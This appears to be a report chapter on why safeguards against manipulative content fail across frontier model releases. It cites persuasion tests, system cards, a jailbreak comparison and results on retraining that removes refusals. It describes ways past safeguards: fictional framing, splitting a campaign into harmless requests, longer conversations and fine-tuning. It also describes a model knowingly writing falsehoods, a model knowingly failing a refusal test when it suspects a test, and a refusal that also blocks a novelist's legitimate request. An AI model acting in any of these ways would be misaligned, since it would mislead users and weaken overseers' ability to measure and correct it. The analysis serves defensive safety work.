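Another remedy is to train models to resist persuasion, which is different from protecting people from it. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had language models try to change other models' opinions, and the attempts usually succeeded. The researchers then trained two open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 7B and 32B, to resist such attempts.

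The researchers started with 9,566 records of human behaviour and had GPT-4o add the reasoning and personality traits that might explain how the people resisted persuasion. The Qwen models first learned to imitate these examples. They then practised against a model that tried to persuade them, and were rewarded mostly for staying consistent on subjects where they had started with a strong view.

Against eight persuaders, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the smaller model's average change of opinion fell from 3.56 to 1.34 points after training, and the larger model's fell from 3.29 to 1.68. The reported reductions are 62% and 49%, but the smaller model's results for the eight persuaders average 3.33 before training, so its reduction is about 60%. Neither model got worse on general tests of ability.

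This training could help where a model is the one being manipulated. In the experiments by Smith and colleagues, one agent talked another into approving work that broke the rules, and a reviewer with this training might have been harder to win over. But the training doesn't make the persuader less persuasive. If the bank's chatbot had it, the chatbot could still influence customers as easily as before.

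It could even make the chatbot worse to deal with. The chatbot is rewarded for holding a position even when the other side has the better argument, so a customer who spotted a real mistake in its sums might struggle to get it to correct them.

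## Why do restrictions on manipulative content fail to hold?

A new model can write manipulative content on request even when its predecessor mostly refused. FAR.AI's APE test measures how often models argue for a statement when told to. FAR.AI found a clear case of this change when it repeated the test in February 2026 on newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### The February 2026 retest

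The table shows how often each model argued for plainly harmful statements.

| Model | Attempt rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Below 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Below 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (the older model) | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | About 25% |

Only two of the twelve models that Kowal and colleagues had tested in 2025, both old and small, complied more often than Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro still argued for 75% of the statements when the prompt no longer mentioned a study or told it to argue as if its life depended on it, so the dramatic wording explains only a small part of the result.

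The reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a request before answering, mattered much more. Extra reasoning may help Gemini 3 Pro notice what a request is for, although the retest doesn't establish why the rate fell. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero whatever the setting. An operator who wants fast, cheap replies will tend to choose a low setting, and a test at the high one wouldn't show how that product behaves.

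Google's rates also varied widely between releases. The company changed the version behind Gemini 2.5 Pro several times over a year, and attempts rose and fell with no overall trend towards refusal. Rates for the cheaper Flash models didn't follow those for the Pro models. Gemini 2.0 Flash argued for nearly every harmful statement, while Gemini 3 Flash argued for considerably fewer than Gemini 3 Pro.

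Developers brought these attempts close to zero in GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but success in one model doesn't automatically carry over to the next. According to FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), attempts had fallen sharply in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and a revised Gemini 2.5 Pro after the group showed its first results to the three companies. Attempts then rose again in Gemini 3 Pro, erasing Google's gains. Developers have to teach each new model to refuse, often with different data, and a gap in that training can go unnoticed if nobody tests persuasion separately.

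Anthropic has had smaller setbacks with later models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model gave harmful replies to 5.3% of single harmful requests of many kinds, up from 3.7% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the increase concerned illegal drugs, so it isn't evidence that manipulation got worse, but it shows that refusals can weaken between releases even at a company that did well in FAR.AI's retest.

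### Refusals depend on the examples in training

A model trained to refuse harmful requests has to infer what the harmful examples have in common. If most of them ask for help with a crime, the model may learn to recognise requests for help but miss other requests that could lead to the same crime. This would explain why GPT-4o, in the 2025 study by Kowal and colleagues, refused to help with crimes that it would argue for.

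In another part of the study, GPT-4o also treated similar crimes differently, arguing for 91% of the statements promoting torture, 83% of those promoting physical violence and 48% of those promoting mass murder. GPT-4.1 refused outright to argue for human trafficking but argued for more than 15% of the statements about physical violence. No sensible policy would draw these distinctions, and the researchers concluded that such replies broke the published rules of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The differences probably come from which examples happened to be in the training data, which outsiders can't check.

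Even the most cautious models in the February retest refused mainly on the worst topics. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 declined to argue for conspiracy theories, or against human control of AI, only 15% to 20% of the time, up from roughly zero. The difference between topics may be partly deliberate, because a developer can reasonably consider an essay claiming the moon landing was faked less dangerous than incitement to murder.

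How a user frames a request also affects whether restrictions hold. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model's failures clustered in requests framed as mock-ups, fiction or role play. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user had described the exercise as academic or historical.

A model may also recognise a problem and go ahead anyway. On the honesty benchmark MASK, Mythos 5.1 sometimes wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its reasoning identified these claims as false, but it wrote them because the system prompt called for them and it judged the harm to be low. That judgement is defensible for the pyramids, but a model that assesses harm case by case might also judge that a small lie about a savings bond does little harm.

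### Identical words can serve different purposes

Better training examples can't fully solve the problem, because honest and manipulative persuasion can use the same words. In one test, Anthropic asked Opus 5 to write several invented people's reactions to a debate. The model declined on the grounds that the posts could serve as templates for faking public support. The same refusal would block both a campaigner who planned to misuse the posts and a novelist who wanted them for a story.

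Sometimes a model can separate the harmful part of a request from the rest. When a tester asked for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places, Mythos 5.1 wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, because the script would work just as well outside the story. A model can't do this with the debate reactions, because the posts are the whole request.

Refusals can also give away useful information. Opus 5 sometimes explained at such length why it wouldn't help with coordinated fake posting that a user could have learned how platforms detect such posting. Mythos 5.1 kept refusing to produce a list of invented supporters, but its refusals described how to put one together. A test that checks only whether the model declined would count both replies as successes.

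An output filter reads the same words, so it has the same difficulty, especially with true statements that mislead by omission.

### A campaign made of ordinary requests

Someone running an influence operation needs propaganda, but may also want a model to debug code, sort posts by topic, edit text and organise data, and none of these other tasks looks manipulative. Anthropic included such work in a new test for Mythos 5.1. The test has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, in which a simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive aim. Even partial help towards that aim counts as a failure.

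Mythos 5.1 helped with the legitimate messages for a social media campaign. It declined to write a coordinated posting schedule or invent past activity for the accounts, which would have made the accounts seem to belong to independent people. That limit is sensible, but the user still has the messages and could write the schedule alone or get it from another model.

The most detailed evidence on splitting up a forbidden task comes from tests of hacking. Outside testers spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working attacks on software. The safeguards blocked requests that stated this aim. In ten sessions, the testers got further by making smaller requests that Anthropic's rules allow. Four of those sessions ended in a working attack, and in all four a weaker second model had supplied the crucial steps.

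Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve similar results without Fable 5.1, so the testers may have gained little from using it. Splitting may be more useful for persuasion than for software attacks, because 50 separate posts don't have to work together the way the parts of an attack do. No published test has directly compared the two.

### Conversations, languages and products that differ from the test

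Developers often test models with single requests, but manipulators can continue the conversation over many messages. Opus 5 declined all 300 harmful election requests when each was sent on its own, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 91% of 120 longer conversations in which a simulated user gradually asked for more. Mythos 5.1 scored 99.7% and 90% on the same two tests.

The simulated user was also trying to get round the model's refusals, and one bad reply was enough to fail a conversation, so length alone doesn't explain these gaps. But Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Mythos 5.1 became less reliable in long conversations. It sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

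Restrictions can also be weaker in some languages. Anthropic runs its general tests in seven languages, but its headline rate combines them, so a weak result in one language could go unnoticed. In a five-week course project, Begmuratov found that the safety training of small models worked less well in Uzbek. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found that safety varied substantially between Indian languages. The audience also matters, since Akbulut and colleagues found different results in different countries.

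Safety also depends on the product around the model. Anthropic measured the rise in harmful replies, from 3.7% for Opus 5 to 5.3% for the newer model, without a system prompt. In its own app, Claude.ai, the system prompt contains safety instructions, and the rates were 1.5% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for the newer model. The newer model was safer in Anthropic's app but less safe for a business that connects to it directly and adds no safety instructions. The bank's savings chatbot could easily be in that position.

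In the long election conversations, though, the app's instructions didn't measurably help. The newer model behaved appropriately 88% of the time in the app and 90% of the time without a system prompt, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Jailbreaks, retraining and open weights

Some users get around safeguards with a jailbreak, an input or modification that makes a model ignore them. When FAR.AI tested GPT-5, it found a way past all the safeguards meant to block dangerous requests in real time, and OpenAI addressed the weakness before the model's release. That test concerned weapons of mass destruction, but a general jailbreak may also make a model produce manipulative content.

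Some companies' models resist jailbreaks better than others. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes a FAR.AI comparison in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood about 1,500 combinations of mostly known attacks, while hundreds succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists jailbreak resistance among the limitations the company is still working on. A model that withstands known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

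Some companies let customers retrain a model on their own examples to suit it to a particular job, but retraining can also remove the model's safeguards. OpenAI screens these examples, yet Kowal and colleagues still removed nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals this way. FAR.AI reports that similar retraining removed nearly all the safeguards of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

Retraining can weaken restrictions by accident too, as it did when Chang and colleagues trained a small model on truthful arguments for harmless claims.

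When customers retrain a model through the developer's own service, the developer can still filter its output and close accounts. A developer that publishes the model's weights (its internal numbers) loses that control because it can't recall the copies that people download and retrain.

Open-weight models don't always need retraining to produce manipulative content. The four that Begmuratov tested argued for between 85% and 100% of 100 conspiracy theories. FAR.AI has found that the "safety gap", or how much more dangerous a model is without its safeguards, is growing. More capable models presumably have more dangerous abilities for the safeguards to block.

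Anthropic's tests of models with reduced safety training give some idea of those abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that, without safeguards, only Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 could complete more than half the tasks in a simulated influence operation. It later made the exercise harder, with campaigns lasting several simulated weeks. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored 29.5 out of 32 on discouraging people from voting and 28.5 on inflaming social divisions, compared with 24 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. The fully trained version refused these tasks.

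Mythos 5.1's scores fall in the range Anthropic associates with the higher of its two tiers for harmful manipulation. At that tier, a model can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, build relationships with its targets and change their beliefs over time. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were close to the test's maximum and the targets were simulated. Real people might have ignored the campaign. Even so, if someone stole this model and removed its refusals, it would probably give them a better campaign tool than its predecessor would.

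### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave better in a test than in ordinary use. If it refuses a request because it detects signs of a test, such as artificial details in the scenario, it may not refuse the same request from a real customer.

A good result is weaker evidence the more tests the model recognises. Suppose it writes ten manipulative replies in 1,000 tests, a failure rate of 1%, and none of them in tests it recognises. If it recognises 400, all ten failures come from the other 600, so its failure rate in conversations it takes to be real is 1.7%. If it recognises 950, the failures come from only 50 conversations, and the rate is 20%.

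A developer can't be sure of these numbers, because a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so. Mythos 5.1 voiced such suspicions about as often as earlier models did. Anthropic looked for unspoken suspicions with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language.

This tool suggested that, in some cases, the model believed its surroundings were fake and knowingly failed a test of its refusals. A model that recognises a test can therefore look worse than it is, as well as better. Anthropic applied the tool to conversations that its monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, so the cases don't show how often either error occurs.

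### What helps, and what each measure misses

Developers can retest every release and setting, combine several safeguards, and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. The table shows how far each measure addresses the causes of failure.

| Cause | Retesting | Layered safeguards | Account monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven refusals | Finds gaps that the test covers | Can block some of what the model misses | Can find users who exploit a gap |
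| Same words, different purpose | Little help | Little help | May reveal the purpose |
| Campaign split into ordinary requests | Helps if the test includes whole campaigns | Little help | Can connect the requests |
| New languages or longer conversations | Helps if the test includes them | Helps if the filters handle them | Some help |
| Jailbreaks | Finds known ones | Attacker has to get past every layer | Can detect repeated attempts |
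| Retraining through the developer | Needs a new test afterwards | Output filters still work | Still works |
| Open weights | Works only before publication | Users can remove them | No reach |
| Recognition of tests | Results may mislead | Filters don't rely on the model's good behaviour | Observes real use |

Retesting a model is cheap. If each run cost the same as the APE runs by Inspect Evals, a developer could test two reasoning settings, with and without a system prompt, in seven languages, for about $150. The 28 runs would take a little over nine hours one after another. Newer models may cost more to test, and the developer would first need to translate the statements, but the expense would still be tiny compared with the cost of training a model.

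A routine like this would probably have caught the change in Gemini 3 Pro before release. It should also cover updates that keep the same product name, such as those to Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it can only find failures someone has thought to test for. A developer that trains its model on the test statements may also improve the score without fixing much else.

Layered safeguards work best when they fail in different cases. Suppose 1,000 people ask for manipulative content, the model wrongly helps 90 of them, and a filter misses 5% of the content requested. If the two make unrelated mistakes, only four or five people succeed. If the filter's mistakes all fall among those 90 cases, as many as 50 could succeed. Mistakes can overlap in this way because a fictional framing that gets past the model may well get past the filter too.

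Safeguards can also interfere with one another. In one of Anthropic's tests, attackers hid harmful instructions in coding tasks. As a precaution, a separate filter often redirected requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, and every successful attack was on that older model. Fable 5.1 resisted the hidden instructions in all 2,826 requests it answered itself.

Account monitoring can limit how often someone tries again. If each long conversation has a 9% chance of producing something harmful, a manipulator who starts ten has about a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after three conversations, the chance falls to about 25%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the user doesn't open a new account. Someone who learns from each refusal would succeed more often.

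Monitoring can also connect requests that look harmless individually, but it produces false alarms and can't show what the same person is doing with another company's model.

The developer of an open-weight model has its last chance to act before it publishes the weights. It can first remove the safeguards from a test copy, measure what that copy will do, and then decide whether to release the weights at all. FAR.AI has published an open-source toolkit for measuring how much a model's behavior changes when its safeguards are removed.
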